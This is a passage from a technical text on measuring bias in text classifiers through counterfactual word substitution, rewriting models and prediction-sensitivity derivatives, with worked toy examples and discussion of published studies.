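Substituting words from a list often violates at least one of these conditions. Changing every cue to a group also tends to change something else, because many words that indicate a group carry other information too.

### Reading naturally

A word list that gives each English pronoun one fixed replacement gets some sentences wrong, because "her" becomes "him" in "I met her" but "his" in "I met her friend". Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, gave two rule-based tools a sentence beginning "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek". One tool returned "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek", and the other changed nothing. Replacing "he" with "they" is harder, because the verb may have to change as well.

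Deleting identity terms avoids the need for substitutes but often leaves gaps in the text. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) deleted the terms from a comment complaining that an article had not mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim", which left three pairs of empty quotation marks. They edited 200 comments about Islam this way, and raters judged only 47% of the results fluent.

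A grammatical sentence can still be odd. People write "transgender athletes" but usually call other athletes just "athletes", so "cisgender athletes" (cisgender means not transgender) is unusual. As Fryer and colleagues point out, the phrase also still refers indirectly to transgender issues.

The toy classifier ignores grammar and word order, so clumsy edits don't affect it. Fryer and colleagues suspect that classifiers built on large language models will be more sensitive to both.

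### The wording of templates

Templates avoid clumsy grammar, but their wording can affect the results. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, 2022) wrote 40 variants of seven of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates, keeping much the same meaning. For example, "The situation makes ⟨person⟩ feel ⟨emotion⟩" became "⟨person⟩ is feeling ⟨emotion⟩ due to the situation". They tested whether a sentiment classifier gave male and female versions of each template different scores on average.

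For 13 of the 40 variants, the conclusion differed from the one for the original template. A significant difference in favour of men disappeared in nine variants and appeared in three, and the direction of the difference reversed in one. The first twelve changes are weaker evidence than they look, because a small change in the average can move a result across the significance threshold.

Seshadri and colleagues also reworded five of the toxicity templates that Dixon and colleagues had introduced. The summed differences in false positive rate fell from 7.69 to 5.78, while the sum for false negative rates rose from 1.22 to 2.77. A developer who sets a limit on either sum could therefore accept a model under one wording and reject it under the other. One template produced 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences, so both sums mostly reflect that template's wording. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports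 findings consistent with these from a wider set of models and more varied rewordings.

A result from a handful of templates describes only those sentences. Writing more variants takes little effort, and the spread of results across them indicates how far to trust the average.

### Changing every cue to the group

The toy classifier gives "Muslim families met at the mosque" log-odds of $-2 + 2 + 1 = 1$ and a score of 0.731. Two edits are possible:

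| Edited text | Log-odds | Score | Difference from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian families met at the mosque | −1 | 0.269 | 0.462 |
| Christian families met at the church | −2 | 0.119 | 0.612 |

A word list that contains "Muslim" but not "mosque" produces only the first text, which misses a quarter of the difference and describes a different, less common event.

The right figure depends on the purpose. Measuring how a moderation service treats comments about Muslims requires the 0.612 difference from changing both words, because people who write about Muslims also write about mosques. To find which weight to correct, a developer needs to change one word at a time. Changing only "mosque" gives a difference of 0.231, and the two single-word differences sum to 0.693, more than the 0.612 from changing both. The effects add exactly in log-odds, where they are 2 for "Muslim", 1 for "mosque"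 and 3 for both.

In *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, Lohia (2022) tries to catch all the cues by substituting several words at once. The procedure finds every listed word in a text and uses a grammatical parser to separate those in independent clauses. It then swaps the words individually and in combination, and removes unrealistic results with a grammar checker and language models. For example, "She is going to church" yields "He is going to church", "She is going to temple" and "He is going to temple".

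Lohia evaluates this with the flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one counterfactual text gets a different label from the original. On a set of online comments, the flip rate over all attributes was 3.11% with single substitutions and 4.38% with multiple ones. For nationality it rose from 2.37% to 5.62%. But the larger set of edited texts includes all the single substitutions, so its flip rate can't be lower. It also includes half-changed sentences, such as one about a statue of Christ in a temple, unless the filters catch them. The increase shows that testing more edits reveals more label changes, but the flip rate doesn't measure whether the extra edits are better comparisons.

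It is also not obvious how many of the words associated with a protected attribute an edit should change. When Qian and colleagues rewrite a text about a man as one about a woman, they leave words like "surgeon" and "pink" unchanged because these words are only statistically associated with gender. They wanted to use the rewritten texts as training data to weaken such associations, and changing surgeons into nurses would have reinforced them. If a measurement leaves the same words unchanged, the score difference excludes any direct effect of "surgeon". "Mosque" is also a proxy, but it is a harder case because its connection to Islam is part of its meaning.

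### Rewriting models

Editing every cue in a long passage requires knowing which words refer to which person, and word lists don't contain that information. Qian and colleagues trained a model to make these edits. They first collected 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages from 524 crowdworkers. One worker marked the words that revealed gender, race or age, another recorded which group each word indicated, and a third rewrote the passage for a new group with as few changes as possible.

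The model takes a passage, one marked word and a target group, and rewrites the passage. Given a paragraph about Queen Victoria and the target "man", it wrote about King Victor, changing the name, the title and many pronouns but leaving Victoria's mother a woman.

Turning the model's output into the human-written version took 5.2 word edits on average, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for the two rule-based tools. The comparison probably favours the model a little, since it was trained on the same kind of human rewriting.

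The human rewrites also had many flaws. Two experts checked each of 300 rewrites, and a flaw counted if either expert reported it. They found 25.7% incomplete or incorrect, most often because the worker had missed a pronoun. One rewritten biography of Charles Darwin reads "In her second year he neglected his medical studies". They also found typos or unnatural phrasing in 18.0%, though a rewrite could have more than one flaw. Even people paid to make careful edits therefore often fail to meet the conditions.

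Fryer and colleagues used LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, without training it for the task. They gave it a few examples of rewriting and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims", and it produced up to 16 versions of each comment. An automatic filter discarded versions that differed too much from the original in wording or meaning, or that a small classifier judged to still be about the group. Human raters then checked the best remaining version against four criteria close to the conditions above: whether it was fluent, whether it avoided any reference to the group, whether it kept the same label, and how similar its meaning was to the original on a scale from 0 to 4.

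The table gives the ratings for comments about Islam, as percentages of the edited texts. A text counts as good if it meets the first three criteria and scores at least 2 for meaning. The stricter standard requires a meaning score of at least 3, which allows deletions and swaps to a similar or neutral term, but not looser changes of topic.

| Method | Fluent | No reference left | Same label | Good | Good, stricter standard |
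|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6 | 87.6 | 99.5 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Word-list substitution | 96.5 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| Polyjuice, an earlier rewriting model | 71.2 | 15.4 | 88.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| LaMDA with filter | 95.7 | 71.1 | 96.3 | 62.3 | 39.3 |

Surprisingly, the word list did better than the large language model, LaMDA. Word lists suit religion because words like "mosque" and "Muslim" have Christian counterparts, and the list replaced all such words in a comment at once. For comments about transgender people, the two methods did about equally badly. Only 36% of LaMDA's texts and 35% of the word list's were good, though the second figure comes from only 20 comments.

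LaMDA's output was nearly always fluent, and its most common failure was leaving in some reference to the group. The filter caused many of the failures. Across four topics, the top-ranked version failed for 200 comments, but for 105 of those, one of the researchers found an acceptable version lower in the ranking. Choosing those versions would have raised the success rate from about 48% to 75%. Language models have improved a lot since 2022, so these figures are better for showing which conditions are hard to meet than for predicting how a current model would do.

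The choice of editing method also changed the measured bias. Fryer and colleagues scored the good texts with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity service. Compared with the original comments about Islam, the average score was 0.08 lower after substitution, 0.15 lower after rewriting by LaMDA and 0.17 lower after deletion. They suggest this may be because Perspective scored all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic. If so, swapping Islam for Christianity would hide part of the effect that removing religion reveals. But the methods also succeeded on different comments, and deletion worked mainly on easy ones, so some of the difference may come from the comments themselves.

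### Changing nothing else

An edit that changes more than the group can create a score difference in a classifier that ignores the group, or enlarge a difference that already exists. The toy classifier gives "Muslim families hate traffic" 0.953 and "Christian families hate traffic" 0.731, a difference of 0.222. If the edit also changes "hate" to "love", the Christian sentence's score falls to 0.119 and the difference grows to 0.833, mostly because of a word unrelated to religion.

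Automatic methods can change more than the protected attribute, which a careful editor would avoid. Lohia's word lists pair "god" with "devil", "holy" with "unholy" and, under disability, "problems" with "solutions". An extended version of the method also replaces the words that contributed most to the classifier's prediction with their opposites, so "He is a polite white man" can become "She is a rude black woman". This raised the flip rate for nationality from 5.62% to as much as 7.24%. A toxicity classifier should score "rude" higher than "polite", so some of the extra flips may be unrelated to nationality.

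The extension makes more sense for finding errors than for measuring bias. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (2020) lists plausibility, diversity and effectiveness at exposing failures among the properties that edited texts should have. Texts that expose failures help developers debug a model. But selecting texts because they change the prediction makes the average difference in output overstate how much the classifier depends on the attribute in ordinary text.

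Automatic word replacement makes mistakes when a word has several meanings. For example, a program that replaces "white" with "Asian" turns "a white shirt" into "an Asian shirt". Some researchers avoid this by leaving "Black" and "white" off their lists, but then the most obvious racial terms go untested. Qian and colleagues solved the problem by having human annotators mark the words that refer to people, which takes more work.

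Facts about the world are harder to keep unchanged. In the audit of 300 rewrites, 44.7% changed a known fact, such as by turning Queen Victoria into King Victor. This hardly matters for a sentiment classifier, but Qian and colleagues warn against using the method on data for detecting misinformation.

Even a good rewrite can change a second protected attribute. Fryer and colleagues highlight a comment about headscarves and Muslim women, which LaMDA rewrote as a comment about yarmulkes and Jewish men. The garment had to change for the comment to make sense, and that required changing the gender too. Any difference between the two comments' scores therefore combines the effects of religion and gender.

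### Names as stand-ins for groups

Many tests indicate race or gender with a first name, because a name fits naturally into almost any sentence. Famous names are unsuitable because they also evoke particular people. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" ought to get very different sentiment scores. Ordinary names also carry information beyond race and gender. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) give the example of Kevin, which Germans associate with lower social class. They also note that Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany.

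Names also don't reliably indicate how people identify. Gautam and colleagues cite a study that checked name-based software against the self-descriptions of nearly 20,000 social science authors, most of them in the United States. The tools' overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%. The software misclassified people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African 55–75% of the time, but people who identified as white, Chinese or Korean less than 10% of the time. One reason is that Black and white American parents give their children many of the same names.

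These error rates are most damaging to studies that guess the race of real people, such as the subjects of biographies. In a swap test, the name usually belongs to no real person, so what matters is which group it suggests. Gautam and colleagues accept that some names indicate perceived group better than they indicate identity. But the test covers only the members of a group whose names suggest that group. A classifier that treats names strongly associated with a group differently may treat a Black woman called Sarah exactly like a white woman called Sarah, unless something else in the text indicates her race.

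People disagree even about which group a single name suggests. When Qian and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rewrite "Malcolm" as African American, some changed the name and others kept it because Malcolm might already be Black. Using many names for each group, matched for age and class where possible, makes it less likely that one name's other associations will determine the result.

### Keeping the correct label

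"That's so gay" is a common insult, and "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues use this pair to illustrate asymmetric counterfactuals, where the edit changes the correct label. A classifier that is right about both sentences has to score them differently, so here a large gap is a sign of accuracy. If a perfect classifier gives every toxic text a score of 1 and every other text a score of 0, its counterfactual gap is

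$$\mathrm{gap}(x) = \frac{\text{number of counterfactual texts in } \Phi(x) \text{ with a different correct label}}{|\Phi(x)|}$$

which is zero only if the text has no asymmetric counterfactuals.

Asymmetry need not involve prejudice. Qian and colleagues give an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "John saw his uncle" does not follow from "John saw his aunt", but changing "aunt" to "uncle" makes it follow.

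In hate speech detection, whether a text counts as hateful can depend on the definition used. Some definitions cover only attacks on minoritised groups, while others cover attacks on any protected category. If a hateful post about women is rewritten to be about men, it may no longer count as hateful under the first kind of definition but still count under the second.

Published checks found that edits usually preserve the label, but they mostly cover cases where asymmetry is rare. One expert relabelled 125 of the texts that Qian and colleagues' model rewrote and agreed with the original label for 116 of them. The texts came from tasks such as judging grammar and matching questions, none of which involved toxicity. Fryer and colleagues' rates of 96% or more for the word list and LaMDA come from comments that were harmless before editing. They excluded toxic comments because many are toxic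 only due to a slur, and removing the slur would change the label.

Garg and colleagues concentrated on harmless comments for a similar reason. If a comment is toxic only because it repeats a stereotype about one group, most substitutions will make it harmless, so most of its counterfactual texts are asymmetric. A harmless comment becomes toxic only if the substitution names a group that the rest of the sentence would insult. They acknowledge that the rule is imperfect, since a harmless comment that mentions "black power" may become toxic when the phrase becomes "white power".

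Their error analysis gives some idea of how much ignoring asymmetry reduces accuracy. The baseline caught 83 toxic comments that the most strongly penalised network missed, and 27 of them had asymmetric counterfactuals. None of the 20 toxic comments that only the penalised network caught had any. This fits the explanation that a network trained to disregard identity terms misses comments that are toxic because of the group they name. But 56 of the 83, about two-thirds, had no asymmetric counterfactual, so most of the additional misses need another explanation.

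Applying the penalty only to harmless comments does not solve the problem. When Garg and colleagues tried this, the gap on *toxic* comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The network had learned nearly the same embedding for every identity term, and because it uses the same embeddings in all comments, it barely distinguishes the terms in toxic ones either. With a strong penalty on harmless comments alone, the average similarity between these embeddings was 0.81 (1 means they point in the same direction), compared with 0.25 in the ordinary network.

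### Choosing which texts should score alike

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, select individual substitutions instead of excluding whole classes of comments. Their example is a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" leaves it hateful in the same way, while replacing it with "women" produces something that hardly makes sense. They use the language model GPT-2 to tell such cases apart. GPT-2 assigns each sentence a probability $P$, the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it. From all the substitutions for a text $x$, they keep

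$$\Phi_{\text{kept}}(x) = \{x' \in \Phi(x) : P(x') \ge P(x)\}$$

GPT-2 should assign a lower probability to a sentence that repeats a stereotype about Muslims when another group is substituted, so the rule drops that substitution and the classifier is allowed to score the two versions differently. The method therefore uses GPT-2's own stereotypes.

To check the idea, the researchers picked 500 posts from the social network Gab for which GPT-2 had ranked the original term above all the alternatives. They hid the term and asked three annotators to choose it from four options. The annotators were right 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so these posts did contain clues to the group. A second check was closer to the intended use. Annotators saw 250 posts with two substitutions each and chose the one that better preserved the post's hatefulness and likelihood. They agreed with GPT-2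 on 63%, a modest result compared with 50% for guessing, and the annotators were the researchers themselves.

The rule tends to reject rare identity terms even where they fit well, because a sentence's probability depends partly on how common the term is. The rule is also one-sided. Unless two versions are equally probable, it keeps the pair if someone wrote the less probable version and drops it if someone wrote the more probable one. It can also exclude harmless sentences that ought to be tested. GPT-2 probably assigns a higher probability to "Muslims condemned the terrorist attack" than to the same sentence about Methodists. If so, the rule drops the comparison, and the test can't show whether the classifier flags the sentence because of the word "Muslims".

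Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then trained hate speech classifiers with logit pairing on the substitutions they had kept. On posts from Gab, the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 73.3. A classifier with no penalty also scored 73.3, while one trained with Garg and colleagues' penalty on all substitutions in harmless posts scored 70.0. On neutral template sentences, where the group mentioned should make no difference, the average difference in log-odds fell from 1.99 to 0.87, but only to 1.98 with Garg and colleagues' version.

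The results on stereotypical sentences are harder to interpret. The difference fell from 2.22 to 0.75, almost the same as with Garg and colleagues' version (0.76). The researchers count this as an improvement, but they selected the training pairs so that the classifier could treat groups differently in such sentences. Training on the selected pairs evidently affects other pairs too, possibly through the same convergence of embeddings that Garg and colleagues observed.

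### Whether race can be changed on its own

A deeper objection to tests that change only the group began as a criticism of a common legal and scientific test for discrimination. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), a US court held that the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

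Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. She objects to its concept of race, rather than to the practical impossibility of changing a person's race. She holds that race is a social category, formed by practices such as slavery, colonisation and segregation, and that it affects what a person's other characteristics mean to others. On this view, no two people can differ only in race, and an experiment that changes only a name or a skin colour reduces race to its outward signs.

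She concludes that finding a causal effect cannot establish discrimination. The word "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it, so using it requires an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of what is fair.

Her argument explains why changing every cue in a text conflicts with changing nothing else. Replacing only the word "Muslim" changes just a sign of the person's religion. If the editor also changes the mosque, the headscarf and the history of the people involved, the result is a different story, and no rule determines where to stop.

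Garg and colleagues reply that their intervention is well defined because they edit words rather than people. The text is the classifier's whole input, so a researcher can change one word, leave the rest alone and run the same program again. The result is the effect of certain words on a score, which is narrower than an effect of race.

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) defends a similar position for hiring experiments that vary the name on a résumé. These experiments manipulate a signal of race, and they are informative about racial discrimination because employers infer the applicant's race from the name. Weinberger adds that "changing someone's race" is often problematic because there are too many ways to do it. One could change a person's appearance, other people's beliefs about the person, or the society the person lives in, and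 each would be a different experiment. Naming the intervention removes the ambiguity. Likewise, 0.462 and 0.612 are both correct answers for the sentence about the mosque, as long as whoever reports them says which words they changed.

Weinberger concedes that causal analysis alone cannot determine whether something counts as a signal of race, because that depends on sociological and moral questions about discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) examine a related view, which they describe as predominant in the field, that the effect of race is simply the effect of *perceived* race. They also examine the common practice of equating that effect with racial discrimination in the legal sense.

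For text classifiers, the reply shows that the measurement is meaningful, but it does not refute Kohler-Hausmann's point about fairness. A swap test can establish that a classifier scores "black power" and "white power" differently. Deciding whether it *should* requires knowing who has used the two slogans and for what purpose, and the edited words don't contain that information.

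## Derivatives with respect to the protected feature

A derivative measures how steeply the classifier's score rises or falls when the feature that carries the protected attribute changes by a tiny amount. It requires only the original text, whereas a substitution test also requires a second text, which is hard to write well. But a tiny change to a word doesn't correspond to any real edit, so the derivative may poorly predict how the score changes when someone replaces the word.

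### Prediction sensitivity

Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning*, define the prediction sensitivity of a classifier $f$ at an input $x$ as

$$\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a}\right|$$

where $a$ is the feature that records the protected attribute, such as the gender column in a table of applicants.

The toy classifier shows how to compute it. The feature $g$ (for "gay") adds $3g$ to the log-odds $z$, which determine the score $f$. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of these two steps:

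$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial g} = \frac{df}{dz}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial g} = f(1-f)\cdot 3$$

For "Some people are gay", this gives $0.731 \times 0.269 \times 3 = 0.590$.

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to networks with millions of steps. While the network computes a score, the software records each operation. It then works backwards from the score, multiplying the derivatives of successive steps. Developers use this procedure in training to find how the error changes with each weight. For prediction sensitivity, they differentiate the score instead of the error, and with respect to the input features instead of the weights. One backward pass gives the derivative for every feature.

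Derivatives save time when there are many words to check. On BERT, Wang and colleagues needed 0.026 seconds per text to compute gradients (the derivatives with respect to all the inputs) and 0.330 seconds to remove each word in turn and rescore the text. The advantage disappears if a test needs only one counterfactual text, because that takes just one more run of the classifier.

### Why confident predictions have small derivatives

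For any classifier that converts log-odds into a score as the toy classifier does,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = f(1-f)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial a}$$

The factor $\partial z/\partial a$ is the effect of the protected feature on the log-odds. The factor $f(1-f)$ depends only on the score. It is 0.25 when the score is 0.5 and approaches 0 as the score approaches 0 or 1. Prediction sensitivity therefore depends both on how strongly the classifier uses the protected feature and on how close its score is to 0.5.

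| Text | Score | Derivative for "gay" | Change in score after swapping "gay" and "straight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.731 | 0.590 | 0.612 |
| Some people are straight | 0.119 | 0.315 | 0.612 |
| I hate gay people | 0.982 | 0.053 | 0.251 |

In "I hate gay people", where the score is already close to 1, the derivative is less than a tenth of its value in "Some people are gay", but substitution still changes the score by 0.251. A developer who looked only at the derivative would conclude that "gay" hardly affects the score in this sentence. The other two rows use the same pair of sentences, but the derivative is almost twice as large at one sentence as at the other.

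This problem is called saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as a flattening of the model's output around the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an extreme example with a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives an example in which the derivative misses an input's effect. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays there. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, although moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The paper proposes integrated gradients, a method that averages the derivative along a path from a neutral input to the actual one.

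A simpler remedy is to differentiate the log-odds instead of the score. In the toy classifier, the derivative for "gay" is then 3 in all three sentences. But this only removes the flattening in the last step. If a network flattens out in an earlier layer, as in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the derivative of the log-odds is zero too.

### Predicting incomes

Maughan and Near tried their measure on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of records about people's work and income. They trained a small neural network to predict from 14 features whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The network predicted high incomes for women at 0.53 times the rate for men, a difference of 4 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 4.5% for women and 8.5% for men.

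Education and occupation tended to have high sensitivities, as one would expect, and the sensitivities for gender and race were also substantial. The feature with the highest average sensitivity was "relationship", which records a person's role in the household, such as husband or wife. Maughan and Near suggest that it acts as a proxy for gender.

They also propose a *fairness monitor* for models in use. The monitor computes the prediction sensitivity of each decision and raises an alarm if the sensitivity exceeds a threshold. To simulate this, they discarded every test prediction whose sensitivity to gender was above the threshold, then measured group disparity among the rest. The disparity shrank as they lowered the threshold.

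The factor $f(1-f)$ makes that result weaker evidence than it seems. A monitor that discards predictions with high sensitivity tends to discard those with scores near 0.5, whatever the reason for those scores. In a classifier like the toy one, where each feature has a fixed weight, it discards only the predictions closest to 0.5, because sensitivity to a given feature depends only on how close the score is to 0.5. A useful control would discard the same number of predictions purely for being close to 0.5 and check whether the disparity falls as much, but Maughan and Near don't report one.

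### Proxies and nearby points

Maughan and Near acknowledge that if a model ignores the gender column but relies on "relationship", its sensitivity to gender is zero, even though its decisions may still disadvantage women. They also warn that sensitivities from different trained models have no common scale. A value of 0.1 may be small in a model whose other features have sensitivities around 10, but large in another.

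A third caveat concerns nearby points. The derivative describes the slope at exactly one input, and nothing guarantees that a slightly different input has a similar slope. Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, address this by adding random noise to the input $n$ times and keeping the largest derivative:

$$\max_{i=1,\dots,n}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}(x+\eta_i)\right|, \quad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

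They take the maximum because an audit should look for the worst case. A limited number of samples can still miss steep regions when there are many features, and adding noise doesn't help if the noise is smaller than the flat region around the input.

Testing this requires knowing which predictions are unfair, and no dataset records that. Ngong and colleagues therefore trained one network normally and another with a method for reducing group disparity. They called a prediction "unfair" if the two networks disagreed about it, but stressed that this is a crude approximation. On Adult, the networks disagreed on 1,015 or 1,280 of 6,188 test cases, depending on the architecture. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal suspects will reoffend, they disagreed on 381 or 422 of 1,235.

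Average sensitivity was higher for the "unfair" predictions on both datasets. On COMPAS, though, the two kinds of prediction had similar-looking distributions, and sensitivity distinguished them only modestly well. Smoothing made little difference, which suggests that the derivatives of these small networks were already fairly smooth.

Uncertainty is a problem here too, because two networks are most likely to disagree about cases near the threshold, where $f(1-f)$ is also largest. Some of the difference in average sensitivity would probably appear even if gender had nothing to do with the disagreements.

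### Monitoring without a protected column

Real systems often don't know a person's race or religion when they make a decision. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, get around this with a *protected status model*: a second network $A$, trained to predict the protected group from the other features. Its derivatives indicate which features reveal the group. The new measure multiplies them by the classifier's derivatives, feature by feature, and adds up the products:

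$$\mathrm{PS}(x) = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial A}{\partial x_i}\right|\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A feature contributes a lot to the sensitivity only if it both reveals the group and affects the decision, so the measure now includes proxies for the group. Developers need to know people's protected groups to train $A$ but not to run the monitor. They record the average sensitivity on test data before release. The monitor then flags decisions whose sensitivity is far above that average, and these can go to a human expert.

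To evaluate the measure, Maughan and colleagues again looked for disagreements between two classifiers, one of them trained on data in which every person also appeared with the opposite value in the protected column. After full training, a randomly chosen disagreement had a higher sensitivity than a randomly chosen agreement 66–70% of the time on Adult and 75–78% of the time on COMPAS, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison may understate how well the measure works, since the second classifier could still discriminate through proxies, or overstate it, because of the same link between disagreement and uncertainty.

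Maughan and colleagues expect false alarms, because the status model can pick up correlations that have no causal significance. They argue that there should be no missed cases as long as the status model captures the correlations correctly and the derivatives are informative. The second condition is demanding, because the status model also saturates. Suppose a status model for the toy classifier gives the probability that a text is about Muslims, with log-odds of $-3 + 6m + 3q$, where $m$ and $q$ stand for "Muslim" and "mosque" as before.

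| Text | Probability from status model | $f(1-f)$ | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| They met at the mosque | 0.500 | 0.197 | 0.737 |
| Muslim families met at the mosque | 0.998 | 0.197 | 0.007 |

The toxicity classifier has the same derivatives in both texts. The measure is a hundred times smaller for the second text only because the status model is nearly certain about it. Without a correction, a monitor based on this measure is least likely to flag the texts that mention the group most explicitly. Rescaling the weights so that they always add up to 1 fixes this and gives 0.328 for both texts.

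The method also requires access to the classifier's internal weights. As Maughan and colleagues acknowledge, this makes it useless to journalists and other outsiders.

### Accumulated prediction sensitivity

Text has no gender column at all. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, generalise the measure so that it can draw on any combination of input features:

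$$P = \mathbf{w}^{T} J\, \mathbf{v}, \qquad J_{k,i} = \left|\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The matrix $J$ has one row for each label and one column for each input feature. Each entry is the absolute derivative of one label's score with respect to one feature. In a neural network, the features are the numbers in the word embeddings, so for a 100-word biography with 300 numbers per word, $J$ has 30,000 columns.

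The vector $\mathbf{w}$ assigns a weight to each label. Krishna and colleagues weight all labels equally, but a developer could give more weight to labels for which unfairness would do more harm. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ assigns a weight to each feature according to how closely it relates to the protected attribute. The weights in each vector are non-negative and add up to 1, so $P$ is a weighted average of derivatives.

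For "Muslim families met at the mosque", the toy classifier has

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.590 & 0.590 & 0.393 & 0.197 \\ 0.590 & 0.590 & 0.393 & 0.197 \end{pmatrix}$$

with columns for "hate", "gay", "Muslim" and "mosque". The rows for "toxic" and "non-toxic" are identical because the two scores always add up to 1, so the choice of $\mathbf{w}$ makes no difference here. Everything depends on $\mathbf{v}$.

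Krishna and colleagues choose $\mathbf{v}$ in two ways. One uses a list of gendered words and divides the weight equally among the ones that occur in the text. The other uses a protected status model, trained to predict gender from the same texts, and weights each feature by the size of that model's derivative. They rescale these weights to sum to 1, which avoids the problem in the table above.

The status model can find words that no list would contain. Krishna and colleagues give the example of "volleyball", which is not gendered but may occur more often in texts about women. In the examples they show, most of the weight fell on words like "she" and "woman", but "social", "architecture" and "cheated" also received some. Their status models identified gender with about 99% accuracy in biographies and 95% in online comments. The disadvantage of such high accuracy is that when pronouns are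 almost always enough to identify gender, training does little to teach a model about words like "volleyball".

In the toy example, a word list containing only "Muslim" gives $P = 0.393$, while the status model from the previous section puts a third of its weight on "mosque" and gives 0.328. Adding "mosque" lowers $P$ even though the word raises the classifier's score, because $P$ is an average and the classifier gives "mosque" less weight than "Muslim". The word "accumulated" is therefore a little misleading. The status model helps when a developer removes the classifier's weight on "Muslim" but leaves its weight on "mosque". $P$ is then zero with the word list and 0.066 with the status model.

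### Zero sensitivity and statistical parity

Krishna and colleagues offer two theorems that connect $P$ to established definitions of fairness. The first divides the features into protected ones, $x_p$, and the rest, $x_l$, and assumes that $\mathbf{v}$ gives weight only to $x_p$. Under this assumption, if the classifier satisfies statistical parity (also called demographic parity), then $P = 0$.

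The proof takes statistical parity to mean that $f(x_p, x_l) = f(x_p', x_l)$ for all values of the protected features. Under this condition, $f$ does not functionally depend on the protected features, whereas statistical parity as Dwork and colleagues define it only compares the outcomes of two groups.

Under the usual definition the theorem is false. Let $x_p$ be 0 or 1, let $x_l = x_p + u$, where $u$ is random noise with the same distribution in both groups, and let

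$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_l - x_p)}}$$

Since $x_l - x_p = u$, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so statistical parity holds exactly. But the derivative with respect to $x_p$ has absolute value $f(1-f)$, which is never zero. In the red car example, subtracting race from car colour likewise left only aggression.

A classifier can also have a zero derivative with respect to the protected feature and still depend on it through a proxy. Krishna and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on 10,000 job applicants, in which women have longer hair than men. A classifier that uses education and hair length has zero sensitivity to the gender column. They recommend using the chain rule to correct for this, multiplying the derivative with respect to hair length by the rate at which hair length changes with gender (7.98 in their data).

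Extended a little, that correction also resolves the counterexample. Add the direct effect of $x_p$ to the effect that passes through $x_l$:

$$\frac{df}{dx_p} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_l}\cdot\frac{dx_l}{dx_p} = -f(1-f) + f(1-f)\cdot 1 = 0$$

The two effects cancel, as they should, if we add them before taking absolute values, but $P$ does not add them first. For biographies, the calculation would require a causal model that nobody has.

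Even for functional dependence, a substitution test cannot establish everything the theorem requires. Suppose the log-odds are $x_p - x_p^2$. They are 0 at both $x_p = 0$ and $x_p = 1$, so swapping the group never changes the score, yet the derivative of the score is 0.25 in absolute value at both points. The embeddings of "he" and "she" are likewise two separate points, and no text gives the network an embedding between them. A classifier can therefore have a counterfactual gap of zero and a positive prediction sensitivity.

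### The Lipschitz bound

The other theorem concerns individual fairness. Suppose that for any two inputs

$$D(f(x), f(x')) \le L\, d(x, x')$$

where $D$ and $d$ are ordinary geometric distances and $L$ is a constant. Then $P \le L$. To prove this, change a single feature by a small amount $\Delta$. The inputs are now $|\Delta|$ apart, so no label's score can have changed by more than $L|\Delta|$. Dividing by $|\Delta|$ and letting it shrink to zero shows that every entry of $J$ is at most $L$, and a weighted average of such entries can't exceed $L$ either.

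The theorem is correct, but it has less bearing on fairness than it appears to. Dwork and colleagues' metric compares people, whereas $d$ here is the distance between two lists of embedding values. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings may be close together. A sentiment classifier with a small $L$ would then have to score them alike, which would be a defect.

The bound also holds for every choice of $\mathbf{v}$, including one that puts all the weight on "dentistry", so a classifier with a small $L$ reacts weakly to everything, including the words it should react to. Conversely, a small $P$ for one text doesn't imply that the classifier treats similar people similarly.

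### Comparison with human judgements

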